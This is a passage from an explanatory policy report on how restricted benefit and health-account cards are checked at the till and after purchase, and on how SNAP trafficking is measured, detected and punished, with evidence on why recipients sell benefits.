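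All of this targets stores that sell barred items. The guidance sets no penalty for a store that wrongly refuses an allowed item and does not tell investigators to look for such refusals. A manager who is unsure about a juice drink therefore has a good reason to flag it as barred, because losing one sale costs much less than losing the right to accept SNAP.

### Health cards and the eligible subtotal

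For FSA and HRA cards, the IRS combines a merchant-level block with an item-level check, which runs on an inventory information approval system (IIAS) in the store. The IRS's proposed rules require an IIAS at general retailers and allow one at any seller (Federal Register, 2007).

Most stores use a common standard from SIGIS, a nonprofit organization that also maintains a list of eligible products. SIGIS's *IIAS Certification* and its other guidance for merchants describe the process:

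1. The store uses the SIGIS list to flag eligible products in its inventory.
2. At the checkout, the till recognizes an FSA or HRA card from its number.
3. The till adds up the flagged products and includes this eligible subtotal in the payment request. It can also give a separate figure for prescriptions.
4. The issuer checks the subtotal against the account balance and the plan's coverage, and approves all or part of it.
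5. The shopper pays for the rest with other money, an arrangement called split tender.
6. The store keeps the details of the purchase for five years in case the IRS audits it.

The issuer learns more here than from an ordinary payment but less than from a WIC purchase. It learns that $23 of a $70 basket is eligible, but not whether the $23 was spent on bandages or cough syrup, because the store doesn't pass on the product details.

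The system is good at blocking grocery purchases on a health card, but it cannot check who will use a product. If an employee buys bandages for a neighbor, the payment goes through, even though an FSA covers only the employee and her family.

The card can fail even when the purchase is valid. A store without an IIAS may sell the same bandages, but the issuer has to refuse the card there. Some stores have the system only at the pharmacy counter, and some chains have it in only some of their branches. A few employers' plans cover only prescriptions, and they may decline a valid purchase if the till does not report the prescription amount. A medical provider can also have trouble taking the card if its bank has given it a non-medical code. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Information Letter Addresses Substantiation Requirements for Debit Card Programs* points out that such a provider could install an IIAS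 to take the card.

### The 90 percent rule for pharmacies

A pharmacy can avoid installing an IIAS if at least 90 percent of its gross receipts in the previous tax year came from items that qualify as medical care, including nonprescription medicines. The IRS announced the rule in 2007 and, after an extension, applied it from July 2009. SIGIS's *IIAS vs 90% Comparison* reproduces the IRS's wording, which applies the test to each store location separately. A branch that makes 91 percent of its receipts from medical items would therefore qualify even if another branch of the same chain fell short at 88 percent.

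Only businesses with category codes for pharmacies or drug sellers can use the exemption, and they must confirm their figures every year. At the till, the pharmacy takes a health card like any other card, and the issuer only checks that the store is on a list of qualifying locations.

The exemption spares a small pharmacy the cost of new equipment but makes the check less accurate. The 90 percent figure covers the store's sales over a year, not a particular basket, and the issuer receives the same kind of request whether a customer buys only greeting cards and chocolate or only insulin. SIGIS therefore tells cardholders that they will most likely have to submit receipts for purchases at these pharmacies, while IIAS purchases usually need none.

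### Proof after the payment

Under substantiation, the money is paid out first and the purchase is checked later. For an FSA payment, the administrator needs a document showing what the employee bought, when, and for how much, and it must come from somebody else, such as the pharmacy or the insurer. In 2021 the IRS answered an account holder's question about these documents in a letter that Tax Notes published as *Substantiation of Medical Expenses Paid by Debit Cards Required* (2021).

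To reduce paperwork, the IRS lets plans accept some card payments without a receipt. Verrill's *Benefits Law Update* (2023), a law firm's newsletter, lists four kinds, including purchases through an IIAS and charges that exactly equal one, two, three, four or five times the patient's copayment. A copayment is the fixed fee a patient pays for a service under her insurance. If it is $20, charges of $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 can pass automatically, but a charge of $35 or $120 needs a receipt. The employer must confirm the copayment amounts with an independent source.

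A copayment match is good evidence because few other purchases at a doctor's office would come to exactly $40. But it checks only the price, so another purchase for the same amount could pass. The opposite error, questioning a valid expense, is probably more common. If a patient pays a $20 copayment and buys a $15 splint on the same visit, both expenses are valid, but the combined charge of $35 does not match, and the administrator will ask her for proof.

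A receipt and any letter of medical necessity give the administrator much better information than is available at the till, but the employee has already spent the money by the time the administrator sees them. If the purchase is ineligible, the plan has to recover the money and may suspend her card until it does.

An HSA owner has no administrator to send receipts to. The bank reports the year's total withdrawals to the IRS, but not what they bought, so in an audit the owner has to support the medical total on her tax return with receipts she has kept. If she cannot, she owes the income tax and the additional 20 percent. This check costs little to run and rarely blocks a purchase, but how well it works depends on how honest she is and how likely she thinks an audit is.

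### One basket under each method

Suppose a shopper fills a basket with these goods, for a total of $60 before tax:

- a gallon of whole milk, $4
- fresh fruit, $6
- a case of cola, $8
- bandages, $7
- a bottle of wine, $15
- a humidifier, $20

In each row of the table, she tries to pay for everything with one restricted card. Her household has a gallon of whole milk and $5 of fruit left on its WIC card. She has a valid letter of medical necessity for the humidifier, but humidifiers aren't on the store's list of eligible health products. Her other accounts have enough money.

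| Check | Approved at the till | Refused at the till | Left for later proof | Error at the till |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashless Debit Card, supermarket not blocked | $60 | $0 | None | Passes $15 of wine |
| Cashless Debit Card, supermarket blocked | $0 | $60 | None | Refuses $45 of allowed goods |
| Cashless Debit Card, product-level blocking | $45, once she removes the wine | $15 | None | None, if the store flagged the wine |
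| WIC | $9 | $51 | None | None, if this milk is on the list |
| SNAP, federal rule | $18 | $42 | None | None, if the store's flags are right |
| SNAP, in a state that bars soda | $10 | $50 | None | None, if the store's flags are right |
| FSA, supermarket with an IIAS | $7 | $53 | None, but she can claim $20 separately | Refuses the $20 humidifier |
| FSA, supermarket without an IIAS | $0 | $60 | None, but she can claim $27 separately | Refuses $27 of medical goods |
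| FSA, pharmacy under the 90 percent rule | $60 | $0 | $60 | Passes $33 of nonmedical goods |
| HSA | $60 | $0 | $60, on her tax return | Passes $33 of nonmedical goods |

The first two rows apply the same Australian rule to the same basket, and no choice of category codes can produce the correct answer of $45.

If her household also receives SNAP, the till applies the most restricted money first. WIC pays for the milk and $5 of the fruit. Under the federal rule, SNAP then pays the remaining $1 for the fruit and $8 for the cola, and she pays $42 herself. This order leaves her more SNAP benefits, which she can spend on a much wider range of food.

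The pharmacy row is a little artificial, since a store with 90 percent medical sales is unlikely to stock all these goods. If one did, her receipt would support $27 for the bandages and the humidifier, and she would have to repay the other $33. The same $27 qualifies under the HSA. If she reports the $33 correctly and has no other medical bills to set against it, she owes income tax on it plus an additional tax of $6.60. If she claims the whole $60 was medical, she pays nothing extra unless an audit finds the mistake.

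## Catching sellers who exchange benefits for cash

Every check at the till depends on the store to report its sales honestly. Suppose a SNAP recipient needs cash and has $100 left on her EBT card. The owner of a corner shop charges the card $100 and gives her $50 in cash and no food. The government then pays him $100 for the sale, and he keeps the other $50. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives this example of trafficking in *Actions Needed to Better Measure and Address Retailer Trafficking* (2018).

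A recipient who sells $100 of benefits for $50 would rather have the cash than the food. The store owner also gains, because he makes far more than he would by selling $100 of groceries, which he would first have to buy from a wholesaler. The trade is a bad deal for anyone who already spends her own cash on food, because she could buy that food with her benefits and keep the whole $100. The people who accept half price probably spend very little of their own cash on food.

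In a less direct version, the owner pays the recipient $50 to borrow her card, uses it to buy $100 of goods at a supermarket, and resells them in his own store, perhaps at a higher price. The supermarket has done nothing wrong, and its records show only a large grocery order.

*The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wilson, 2021) points out that trafficking does not cost the federal government anything extra. When a household sells $100 in benefits to a shopkeeper for $50 in cash, the government pays the same $100 it would have paid anyway. But the shopkeeper keeps $50 meant for the household's groceries, and the household can spend the other $50 on anything.

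### Why an item-level check cannot stop it

An item-level check does not show whether anyone carried the goods out of the shop. If the shop's card terminal is separate from its till, the owner can type in $100. If the two are connected, he can scan $100 of rice and beans and put them back on the shelf. Either way, the state's processor has no reason to refuse the payment.

Even WIC's stricter system would only force a seller who exchanges benefits for cash to scan foods still on the household's balance. Better product lists and more reliable software would not help, because both are working correctly.

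A customer would ordinarily complain if a shop charged her for food she did not receive. But a customer who exchanges benefits for cash has agreed to the false sale and entered her PIN, and she could lose her benefits if she reported it. An agency that wants to catch the owner therefore has to look at his sales as a whole or send in someone to pose as a customer.

### The legal definition

Federal regulations define trafficking broadly, and USDA widened the definition in February 2013. It covers buying, selling or stealing benefits for cash or anything other than eligible food, whether a person acts alone or through others. It separately lists trades for guns, ammunition, explosives and controlled drugs. It also covers buying drinks with benefits just to empty the containers and collect the deposits, reselling food bought with benefits, and knowingly buying such food. Attempts also count,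 so an owner who tries to buy benefits can be charged even if the deal fails.

Recipients and thieves can commit some of these offenses without a store's help. But authorized stores redeem almost all benefits for government money, so USDA concentrates on stores.

A store that lets a customer buy beer with her benefits has also broken the rules, but USDA normally records this as the sale of an ineligible item, not as trafficking. When USDA announces how many stores it has punished, its totals often combine the two violations, so they can't be read as counts of trafficking alone.

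### Estimates for 2015 to 2017

USDA has commissioned eight studies of how much trafficking takes place. Wilson's is the latest, and USDA does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

Wilson gives two sets of figures, each using a different definition. The broad definition counts every store that trafficked with an investigator and every store that USDA permanently disqualified, whatever the reason. The narrow definition counts a store only if USDA's records give trafficking as the reason for disqualifying it and the store was still disqualified in September 2018, which excludes stores whose owners had cleared their names by then.

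| Annual average, 2015–2017 | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits trafficked | $1.27 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Share of all benefits spent | 2.0 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Share of stores that trafficked at some point in the three years | 14.3 percent | 12.7 percent |
| Small stores' share of the trafficking | 95 percent | 99 percent |

The narrow definition measures trafficking better, but only the broad one allows comparison with earlier studies. The two are easy to mix up. For example, USDA's *The Extent of Trafficking in SNAP*, a summary page for Wilson's study, lists 1.6 percent and 12.7 percent, which are based on the narrow definition, beside $1.27 billion, which is based on the broad one.

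Under both definitions, small stores accounted for nearly all of the trafficking, though they took only about 15 percent of SNAP benefits. About a quarter of small groceries trafficked, as did 21 percent of convenience stores under the broad definition and 17 percent under the narrow one. Among supermarkets and large groceries, 0.3 percent or less did.

This pattern is plausible. An owner who works at his own till can keep the profit and hide the exchange, while a supermarket clerk would have to get around managers and the chain's accounts. But USDA also scrutinizes large stores less. According to GAO, USDA leaves supermarkets off its main list of suspicious stores because they have their own measures against fraud. Purchases with borrowed cards also take place mainly in large stores, even when the owner of a small shop arranges them.

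These figures leave out some kinds of SNAP fraud, such as recipients lying about their income, though people often quote them as measuring all fraud in the program. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* noted that no fraud rate for recipients existed.

### How the method works

USDA cannot just count the stores it catches, because it misses many. Nor can it treat the stores it investigates as typical, because it chose them for looking suspicious. Wilson's method, which dates back to the 1993 study, tries to correct for this in four steps:

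1. Take the stores that USDA and other agencies looked into during the three years, either undercover or because of unusual transactions. There were 24,484 of them, and 5,536, or 22.6 percent, had trafficked under the broad definition.
2. Compare them with all 311,697 stores by type, ownership, volume of SNAP sales, and the poverty and population density of the neighborhood. Small groceries, for instance, made up 23 percent of the investigated stores but only 7 percent of all stores.
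3. Give each investigated store a weight, and keep adjusting the weights until the group matches the full population on all five characteristics. Small groceries end up counting for less and supermarkets for more, and the share of stores that trafficked falls to 14.3 percent.
4. Assume that 90 percent of the benefits spent at a small trafficking store were trafficked, or 40 percent at a large one, and add up the dollars.

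The weights correct for investigating too many small groceries, but not for picking the most suspicious ones. Among urban convenience stores of similar size, USDA is much more likely to investigate one with strange transactions than one with ordinary sales, but the method uses the suspicious stores to represent the ordinary ones. This probably makes the estimate too high.

The method also misses some trafficking, because some owners trade only with people they know and an undercover investigator is a stranger to them. Wilson thinks the method overstates trafficking on balance, which seems right given how USDA picks the stores.

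Weighting can also make an estimate depend heavily on a single case. Investigators looked into 189 stores owned by publicly traded companies and counted one as trafficking under the broad definition. After weighting, that one case produced an estimate of 980 trafficking stores and $33 million in trafficking a year. The narrow definition excluded the store, so the estimate for publicly traded companies fell to zero.

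Estimates for particular neighborhoods also depend heavily on the definition used. In the poorest areas, estimated trafficking falls from $456 million a year under the broad definition to $180 million under the narrow one, although the number of trafficking stores falls by only 17 percent. Basing policy for poor neighborhoods on either figure would be unwise.

One of Wilson's appendix tables also looks wrong. It shows the investigated small groceries taking $3.8 billion in benefits over three years, when all small groceries together took $2.5 billion. If the table overstates every investigated store's sales by the same factor, the error cancels out in the weighting and does not affect the national estimate.

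Investigating a random sample of stores would solve most of these problems. USDA studied the idea and rejected it as too expensive. GAO reports that a random sample would have cost between $11.5 million and $38 million, while the 2017 study cost about $67,000. That is a large difference for a research budget, but even $38 million is less than 4 percent of the amount USDA estimates stores traffic in a year.

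### GAO's criticism

GAO mainly criticized the assumption in the fourth step. A former USDA official told its auditors that the figures of 90 and 40 percent came from conversations with investigators in the 1990s. The investigators disagreed about the true share, which could range from one dishonest employee's sales to nearly everything sold in a shop that was only a front. They generally agreed, though, that both figures were too high. USDA preferred an overestimate to an underestimate and never went back to check the figures.

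Suppose a small grocery accepts $40,000 in SNAP benefits a year, about the average for its type, and the owner buys some benefits for cash from an undercover investigator. Suppose also that after weighting, this grocery represents four similar ones. The table shows how much the assumption changes the grocery's contribution to the national estimate.

| | If 90 percent was trafficked | If 50 percent was trafficked |
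|---|---|---|
| SNAP benefits accepted in a year | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Counted as trafficked | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| Counted as real food sales | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Added to the national dollar estimate | $144,000 | $80,000 |
| Added to the number of trafficking stores | 4 | 4 |

The investigator's evidence, which is the same in both columns, shows that the owner was willing to traffic but not how often he did. The assumption therefore doesn't affect the estimated share of stores that trafficked, but the dollar estimate depends on it almost entirely. If 50 percent were right for every small store, Wilson's broad national estimate would fall from $1.27 billion to about $730 million.

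USDA could check the assumption fairly cheaply. When prosecutors take a store owner to court, USDA's inspector general already estimates how much the store trafficked by looking for suspicious patterns in its transactions. USDA could do the same for a larger group of stores it has caught. GAO recommended such a check, and USDA generally agreed, but Wilson's study still used 90 and 40 percent and called them "unrealistically high."

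GAO also objected that USDA presented its estimates as precise numbers and disclosed the uncertainty only in the appendices. For 2012 to 2014, USDA had reported about $1 billion a year. Using the appendices, GAO found that the figure could have been anywhere from $960 million to $4.7 billion.

The low end of this range comes from recalculating the estimate with different selections of the investigated stores, and the high end comes from changing the definition of a suspicious or trafficking store. Wilson tests the definition by assuming that 18 percent of the stores that USDA had flagged and then cleared did traffic, which raises the estimate for 2015 to 2017 to $4.3 billion. There is little evidence for the 18 percent, so the high end is better read as a warning than as a likely value.

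Neither test changes the 90 percent assumption. If it were 50 percent for small stores, the estimate for 2012 to 2014 would be about $630 million, well below the bottom of GAO's range. The true figure could easily be lower than any USDA has published for those years.

### The trend since 1993

The study before Wilson's, *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Willey, Fettig and Hale, 2017), gives the estimates back to 1993. The last row of the table adds Wilson's broad estimate.

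| Period | Version of the method | Trafficked per year | Share of benefits | Share of stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Original | $811 million | 3.8 percent | 9.4 percent |
| 1996–1998 | Original | $660 million | 3.5 percent | 11.7 percent |
| 1999–2002 | Revised | $393 million | 2.5 percent | 9.3 percent |
| 2002–2005 | Current | $241 million | 1.0 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 2006–2008 | Current | $330 million | 1.0 percent | 8.2 percent |
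| 2009–2011 | Current | $858 million | 1.3 percent | 10.5 percent |
| 2012–2014 | Current | $1,077 million | 1.5 percent | 11.8 percent |
| 2015–2017 | Current | $1,271 million | 2.0 percent | 14.3 percent |

The share of benefits that stores trafficked fell by almost three-quarters between 1993 and 2002–2005. Over the same years, the program replaced paper coupons with EBT cards, which were only a pilot project in 1993 but a major way to pay by the time of the 1999–2002 study. Willey and colleagues suggest that the fall in trafficking may reflect this change.

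Cards should help catch sellers who exchange benefits for cash. People could pass paper coupons from hand to hand like cash, without leaving a record of the sale. To traffic with a card, a store owner needs the recipient's PIN and an authorized terminal, and every false sale leaves a record of the store, the time and the amount. USDA described its new tools for analyzing these records as powerful.

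But USDA changed its method at the same time. The first two estimates used only undercover investigations, more than 11,000 for the first and more than 10,000 for the second. The 1999–2002 study added cases built on card records. The estimated rate fell from 2.5 percent to 1.0 percent in the 2002–2005 study, which added a much broader group of mildly suspicious stores, covering almost one in five stores. Most of the added stores had not trafficked, so including them would tend to lower the estimate even if trafficking had not changed.

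No estimate of trafficking from before the switch to cards uses the same method as one from after it. The only early estimates that share a method, for 1993 and 1996–1998, show a small fall in the share of benefits trafficked and a rise in the share of stores that trafficked. Cards probably reduced trafficking, but these figures cannot show by how much.

The estimates have used a consistent method since 2002–2005, and the trafficking rate doubled in a little over a decade, even though benefit cards were already in use nationwide. Much of the growth in dollars trafficked came from the growth of SNAP. But the program's growth cannot explain the latest rise, because total spending fell from $72.1 billion a year in 2012–2014 to $65.1 billion in 2015–2017 while estimated trafficking rose.

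Part of the increase in the share of stores that trafficked came from convenience stores, which grew from 44 to 49 percent of all stores between those two periods. If each type of store had kept its earlier trafficking rate, this change would have raised the share from 11.8 percent to about 12.5 percent. The actual figure was 14.3 percent, so most of the increase came from higher rates within store types.

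Some of that increase may reflect better detection. The estimate starts from the stores that USDA catches, so if the agency's analysts get better at choosing which stores to investigate, the estimate rises even if owners behave as before.

### Finding the stores

USDA's main tool is ALERT, a system that scans about 250 million SNAP transactions a month for patterns that suggest trafficking. It scores each store, and those with high enough scores can go on a watch list for analysts to review, unless they are in the large-store categories. Tips from a fraud hotline can also put a store on the list.

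One warning sign is an average sale that is too large for the type of store. The owner of a corner shop that stocks mostly snacks and drinks would struggle to explain a long series of $150 SNAP sales. Analysts also compare the shop with similar ones in the same ZIP code, which helps them account for unusual shopping habits shared by the whole neighborhood.

A high score is only a reason to look more closely, since a shop might score high because it sells expensive boxes of meat or is the only grocery within walking distance. More than three-quarters of the stores in Wilson's investigated group were not counted as trafficking. If the analysts still think the pattern shows trafficking, USDA sends the owner a letter listing the charges, and the owner can respond before USDA decides. The owner can then ask for a review within USDA and, if that fails, go to federal court.

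The other approach is to send an undercover investigator or informant into the shop with an EBT card to try to exchange benefits for cash. If the owner agrees, this is much more direct evidence than a pattern in the data. But undercover purchases take staff time and work poorly on an owner who exchanges benefits only with regular customers. Transaction records are more useful for finding him, because his false sales appear in the data even when he knows the customers well.

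USDA also lets police in 28 states use EBT cards in their own undercover work. GAO reports that police opened 1,955 of these cases between fiscal 2012 and 2018. Only 139 stores, or 7 percent, lost their authorization permanently, and 69 percent of the cases ended with no further action. Some of the stores in that 69 percent were presumably honest, while others exchanged benefits for cash but avoided getting caught, and the totals do not separate the two groups.

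### Disqualification and its deterrent effect

The usual penalty for trafficking is permanent disqualification from SNAP. In fiscal 2017, USDA permanently disqualified 1,661 stores for trafficking or for lying on their applications. An owner can ask to pay a fine and stay in SNAP instead, but only if he can show that he had an effective program to prevent violations and meets some other conditions. USDA agreed to this 40 times between fiscal 2007 and 2017, and the fines averaged about $38,000.

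USDA's inspector general pursues some cases as crimes, and convictions rose from 79 in fiscal 2007 to 311 in fiscal 2017. But a criminal case takes longer to build, and the store may keep trafficking in the meantime. USDA and the inspector general have since agreed that USDA can act against smaller stores without asking the inspector general first.

How much enforcement deters a store owner depends on his chance of being caught and on what he then loses. Under the narrow definition, 5,026 investigated stores had trafficked over three years, compared with an estimated 39,474 trafficking stores nationwide. By these figures, USDA and its partners caught about one in eight. If the national estimate is too high, the owner's chance of being caught is higher than that.

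The penalty is also weakest for the worst offenders. Suppose the small grocery in the earlier example does traffic $36,000 a year and pays recipients half, so the owner makes $18,000 a year. If USDA disqualifies him after three years, he has already made $54,000, and he loses only his future trafficking income and his profit on $4,000 a year of legitimate SNAP sales. A supermarket with millions of dollars in legitimate SNAP sales would lose far more, which is another reason trafficking is rare there.

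A fine on top of disqualification would take back some of the past profit. In 2008, Congress gave USDA the power to impose both. In 2012, USDA proposed a rule that it expected to bring in another $174 million a year in penalties, but GAO found in late 2018 that USDA had not finalized it. In fiscal 2017, USDA imposed less than $100,000 in fines for trafficking. Larger fines might be hard to collect, since USDA has said it passes most of its penalties against retailers to the Treasury, which never collects them.

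Owners have also found ways around disqualification. In 2013, the inspector general found that some had transferred their shops to a spouse, relative or employee and kept operating. At the time of GAO's audit, an owner who lost authorization for one shop could still accept SNAP at others. Since 2012, USDA has asked high-risk applicants for more documents, such as a bank letter naming everyone who can sign for the store's account. But it dropped a plan to recheck high-risk stores every year, so it reviews them on the same five-year cycle as other stores.

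Stocking rules are meant to keep fronts out. A shop once needed as few as 12 staple food items to qualify, and from 2018 it generally needed 36. Under a rule that USDA (2026) published in May, most stores must carry seven varieties in each of four food groups, up from three. They had to comply by November 4, 2026, or risk losing their authorization, according to USDA's *New Guidance on How to Meet the Updated Staple Food Stocking Standards* (2026). When it announced the rule, USDA said that stores with the minimum stock had the most violations, including trafficking. A stricter rule makes a front more expensive to run, but it could also drive out honest shops in places with few other stores, which is why USDA originally kept the requirement low.

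None of this work measures deterrence directly. Permanent disqualifications for trafficking nearly doubled between fiscal 2007 and 2017, while the estimated trafficking rate also doubled. Disqualification may still deter trafficking, since catching more stores can raise the estimate, and trafficking might have grown faster without the disqualifications. A better test would compare trafficking patterns at nearby stores before and after USDA disqualifies one of them.

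### The New York operation of September 2026

USDA has recently run large enforcement operations in several places. It announced one with Ohio's state investigators in June (USDA, 2026) and reported searches of several Los Angeles stores in July (USDA, 2026). On September 18, it announced action against 170 New York City retailers after hundreds of undercover investigations, according to a press release reprinted by The Gilmer Mirror as *USDA's Operation SNAP Back Hits the Five Boroughs* (2026).

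The charges included trafficking and the sale of ineligible goods such as alcohol. The penalties ranged from temporary removal to permanent disqualification and fines, and USDA referred several cases for criminal investigation. USDA did not say how many stores faced each charge, exactly how many it had tested, or how it had chosen them, so the 170 cases cannot show how common trafficking is in New York.

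An earlier dispute in the Bronx shows why the type of charge matters. In July, a bodega owner sued after he lost the right to accept SNAP because of a sting. Raw Story's *'Unethical' Trump admin sting operation starves poor community of food* (2026) gives his account that the case was about an alleged bottle of Clorox and that the neighborhood lost a source of food as a result. If he is right, USDA excluded his shop over a household product rather than for exchanging benefits for cash.

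In the New York announcement, USDA also said the administration had stopped more than $5.8 billion of fraud since taking office, including by disqualifying or suspending nearly 6,000 retailers. If all the money came from those retailers, it would average almost $1 million each. The average small store accepted only about $37,000 a year in SNAP benefits between 2015 and 2017, so the total probably includes other kinds of fraud or losses that USDA expects to prevent.

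## Resale, swaps and theft

A recipient can also turn benefits into cash without a dishonest store's help. Suppose she buys $100 of groceries at a supermarket with her EBT card and sells them to a neighbor for $65. The supermarket sold only eligible food, the state's processor approved a genuine card with the right PIN, and the purchase looks like any other grocery purchase in USDA's transaction data. Reselling food bought with SNAP counts as trafficking, but only she and the neighbor know about the sale.

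No national estimate covers sales like this one. USDA's trafficking estimates cover stores, and researchers have learned about recipients from interviews and a few surveys. Theft by outsiders is better documented because victims find their accounts empty and complain. Several organizations have estimated the losses in dollars, but their estimates differ.

### Four ways to get cash from an honest store

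Some recipients buy food and resell it. Sealed, long-lasting and familiar goods such as infant formula or energy drinks are the easiest to resell, because buyers can trust them and small shops can put them straight on their shelves. Recipients can also make something from the food before selling it. Families in a 2015 book by the researchers Kathryn Edin and Luke Shaefer bought Kool-Aid, froze it into popsicles and sold them from home at a small profit, according to Common Dreams (2015). This was illegal resale if they bought the Kool-Aid with SNAP benefits.

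A recipient can instead shop for somebody who repays her in cash. A neighbor gives her his list, she pays with her EBT card, and he hands her, say, $80 for $100 of food. Because he chose the food, he should be willing to pay more than he would for a box of groceries that she chose. People can also do this without meaning to break a rule, as when a woman buys her mother's groceries and her mother pays her back. In interviews for the Census Bureau's *Testing SNAP Client Messaging and Application Forms*, recipients often found the rules on selling benefits unclear. The rules appeared in long lists of penalties, next to trades for firearms and explosives, and the word "trafficking" made people think of drugs or sex.

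She can also lend or sell the card itself along with its PIN, since the payment system doesn't check who enters it. But the two sides have to trust each other, because the buyer could spend more than agreed and the seller could report the card lost before the buyer uses it.

Finally, she can buy drinks, pour them out and return the containers for the deposit. Suppose her state has a ten-cent deposit and a pack of 40 small bottles of water costs $5. The deposit adds $4, so if her benefits cover the deposit, she spends $9 in benefits to get $4 in cash, or 44 cents on the dollar. With 24 cans of soda at $12, she would spend $14.40 to get $2.40, or 17 cents on the dollar. Barring soda does little to prevent this, because cheap water gives a much better return.

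Interviewers have recorded many accounts of recipients selling benefits, but often didn't note which of these methods the recipients used. The deposit trick is the least documented. Officials included it in the definition of trafficking, but that doesn't show how many people do it.

### What recipients need the cash for

SNAP does not pay for electricity, rent or soap, and some households have almost no other income. Edin (2020), a sociologist at Princeton, told Congress that SNAP fraud is rare overall but that extremely poor families commonly trade benefits for cash at 50 to 60 cents on the dollar. She defined extremely poor families as households with children that reported less than $2 a day per person in cash income. She and her colleagues had followed 18 families in Chicago, Cleveland, Appalachia and the Mississippi Delta for months and sometimes years.

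One mother in the Delta routinely traded about $600 of SNAP benefits for $300 to pay her utility bill. The rest of her benefits ran out about a week into the month, and her children went hungry.

Type Investigations (2010) interviewed ten women in Hartford, Connecticut, who traded their benefits. One of them, whom the article calls Eva, had lost her cash welfare and received $526 a month in SNAP. She traded through a convenience store, so hers was a case of retailer trafficking. Each month she paid off her tab at the store and bought food, then bought detergent, tampons and other household goods at a rate of one dollar of benefits for 70 cents of goods. She usually had $150 to $200 in benefits left, which she sold at the same rate for $105 to $140 in cash. She spent the cash on the phone and utility bills, the rent and, after some saving, a pair of sneakers for her five-year-old.

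Edin's method suits the subject, because people are more likely to admit a crime to someone they have known for months. But she chose her 18 families for their extreme poverty, and so few cases can't be used to estimate a rate for more than 22 million households. For a larger study, USDA's *Examining the Growth of the Zero-Income SNAP Caseload*, interviewers contacted about 300 recipients who had reported no income but completed only 50 interviews. The researchers warned that their findings did not generalize even to other recipients without income.

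Confirmed fraud by recipients in state records comes to $64 million a year, or about 0.08 percent of benefits, according to *Scammers Steal SNAP Benefits With Skimmers, but Congress Won't Act* (Hager, 2026), a ProPublica investigation. That total covers every kind of intentional violation, not just selling benefits, and leaves out fraud the states did not catch.

### What a recipient loses by converting $100

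The best general figure for the resale price of benefits is old. *What Are Food Stamps Worth?* (Whitmore 2002) reported survey evidence that food stamps sold for about 65 percent of face value.

Suppose a mother has $300 in benefits and no cash, and owes $65 on her phone bill. At Whitmore's price, she can pay the bill by selling $100 of benefits, which leaves her family $200 for food. If she earns some money later in the month and wants to replace the food, it will cost her $100, which is $35 more than she got for the benefits. At the lower end of Edin's range, 50 cents on the dollar, she would have to sell $130 of benefits to pay the same bill.

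Economists call a household inframarginal if it already spends more on the allowed goods than its benefit is worth, and so has no need to sell the benefit for cash. Using experiments in two states that compared cash with food stamps, Whitmore estimated that 20 to 30 percent of recipients would spend less on food than the value of their benefit if they received it in cash. The rest had little reason to sell their benefits at a discount, except perhaps when a bill arrived before payday.

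Whitmore also estimated that recipients in that 20 to 30 percent valued their benefits at 80 percent of face value on average. They can still gain by selling some of their benefits for 65 percent, because 80 percent is an average over the whole benefit and the last dollars are worth less to them than the first. If a household values $300 of benefits at $240, the first $200 may be worth the full $200 because it would have bought that food anyway. The last $100 is then worth only $40 to the household, so selling it for $65 leaves the household better off.

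The buyer, meanwhile, can get the same groceries legally at full price, so he needs a saving that makes the trade worth his while. Three things affect how large it has to be:

- **Risk.** Both sides are breaking the law, and either may cheat the other. A recipient who is caught can lose her benefits, which makes her ask for more, while the buyer's own risk makes him offer less.
- **Search cost.** A recipient has to find somebody with cash who wants her food now. A shop that buys benefits every day saves her the search, which helps explain why so much of the trade goes through stores.
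- **Ease of selling the goods.** A case of energy drinks keeps for months and has a well-known price. Fresh chicken has to sell the same day.

Sellers in urgent need also accept lower prices. A mother whose power company is about to cut her off cannot wait for a better offer. Whitmore's 65 cents and Edin's 50 to 60 cents reflect all of these pressures, and neither source separates them.

### WIC formula for sale online

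WIC provides set quantities, so a household can end up with more of an item than it needs. For example, a mother who breastfeeds more than she expected may have several cans of infant formula left over. Formula is the obvious thing to sell because it is expensive, comes in sealed containers and has a steady supply of new buyers.

According to GAO's 2015 testimony to Congress, *Nutrition Assistance*, USDA had no data on how much WIC formula participants sold online. Officials in five of the 12 states GAO asked had found participants offering it online. GAO also monitored one classified advertising site in four large metropolitan areas for 30 days. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's summary of the hearing reports that two of the 2,726 advertisements for formula openly identified it as WIC formula, and another 481 offered a brand, type, container size and quantity consistent with what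 WIC provides.

The openly labeled advertisements made up less than 0.1 percent of the total, while all 483 made up almost 18 percent. The low figure is surely too low, because sellers have good reason not to mention WIC. The high figure is probably much too high, because a parent who paid cash for the state's contract brand would post an identical advertisement. The search also missed other websites, private groups and sales between friends. The results show that some participants tried to sell formula, but they cannot be used to estimate a national rate.

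GAO recommended that USDA make sure participants knew about the ban on selling formula, require states to explain how they looked for sales, and assess ways to monitor online sales. USDA agreed. Smaller allowances would also leave less formula to sell, but they would be a serious problem for mothers who need it. USDA had already reduced the allowance for partially breastfed infants, partly to encourage breastfeeding.

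### Workarounds in Australia

People on Australia's Cashless Debit Card had more cash than most of the families Edin met, because at least 20 percent of their payment arrived as ordinary money. They could also trade a far wider range of goods. A cardholder could buy a friend a television, a tank of gas or a week's groceries, and the friend could repay them in cash. A wider choice of goods makes it easier to find something that a person with cash already wants, so the discount would probably be smaller than for SNAP.

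People could also get around the card's restrictions with gift cards, since a merchant-level block could not stop them from buying these at a supermarket. The Minderoo Foundation (2019), a charity that backed the card, listed gift cards, alcohol and gambling purchases as ways around it and wanted major retailers to block individual products.

The government's evaluators looked mainly at whether the card reduced drinking, drug use and gambling. But a draft of the University of Adelaide's evaluation also suggested that some crime may have increased, with links to fraud and the exploitation of older people, according to *Cashless Welfare Does Not Decrease Crime or Gambling*, the campaign group Cash Matters' account of reporting by Guardian Australia. One plausible reason is that people on the age pension generally stayed off the card, so their pensions became the easiest source of cash for relatives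 whose own payments were restricted.

Australians call persistent demands on relatives for money "humbugging". Minderoo proposed offering a similar card to people not on welfare, so that they too could keep their money in a form harder to hand over. This suggests that even the card's supporters expected some of the pressure to fall on people with cash.

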